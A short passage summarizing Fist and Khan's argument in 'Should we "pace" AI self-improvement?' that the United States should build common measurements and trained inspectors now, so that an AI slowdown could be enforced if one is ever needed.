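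In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan suggest that the United States prepare now for a possible slowdown, before that dispute is settled. They favor steps that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Common measurements and trained inspectors would qualify. Both take time to develop, so a government that waits until it is certain it needs a slowdown may have no means of enforcing one.
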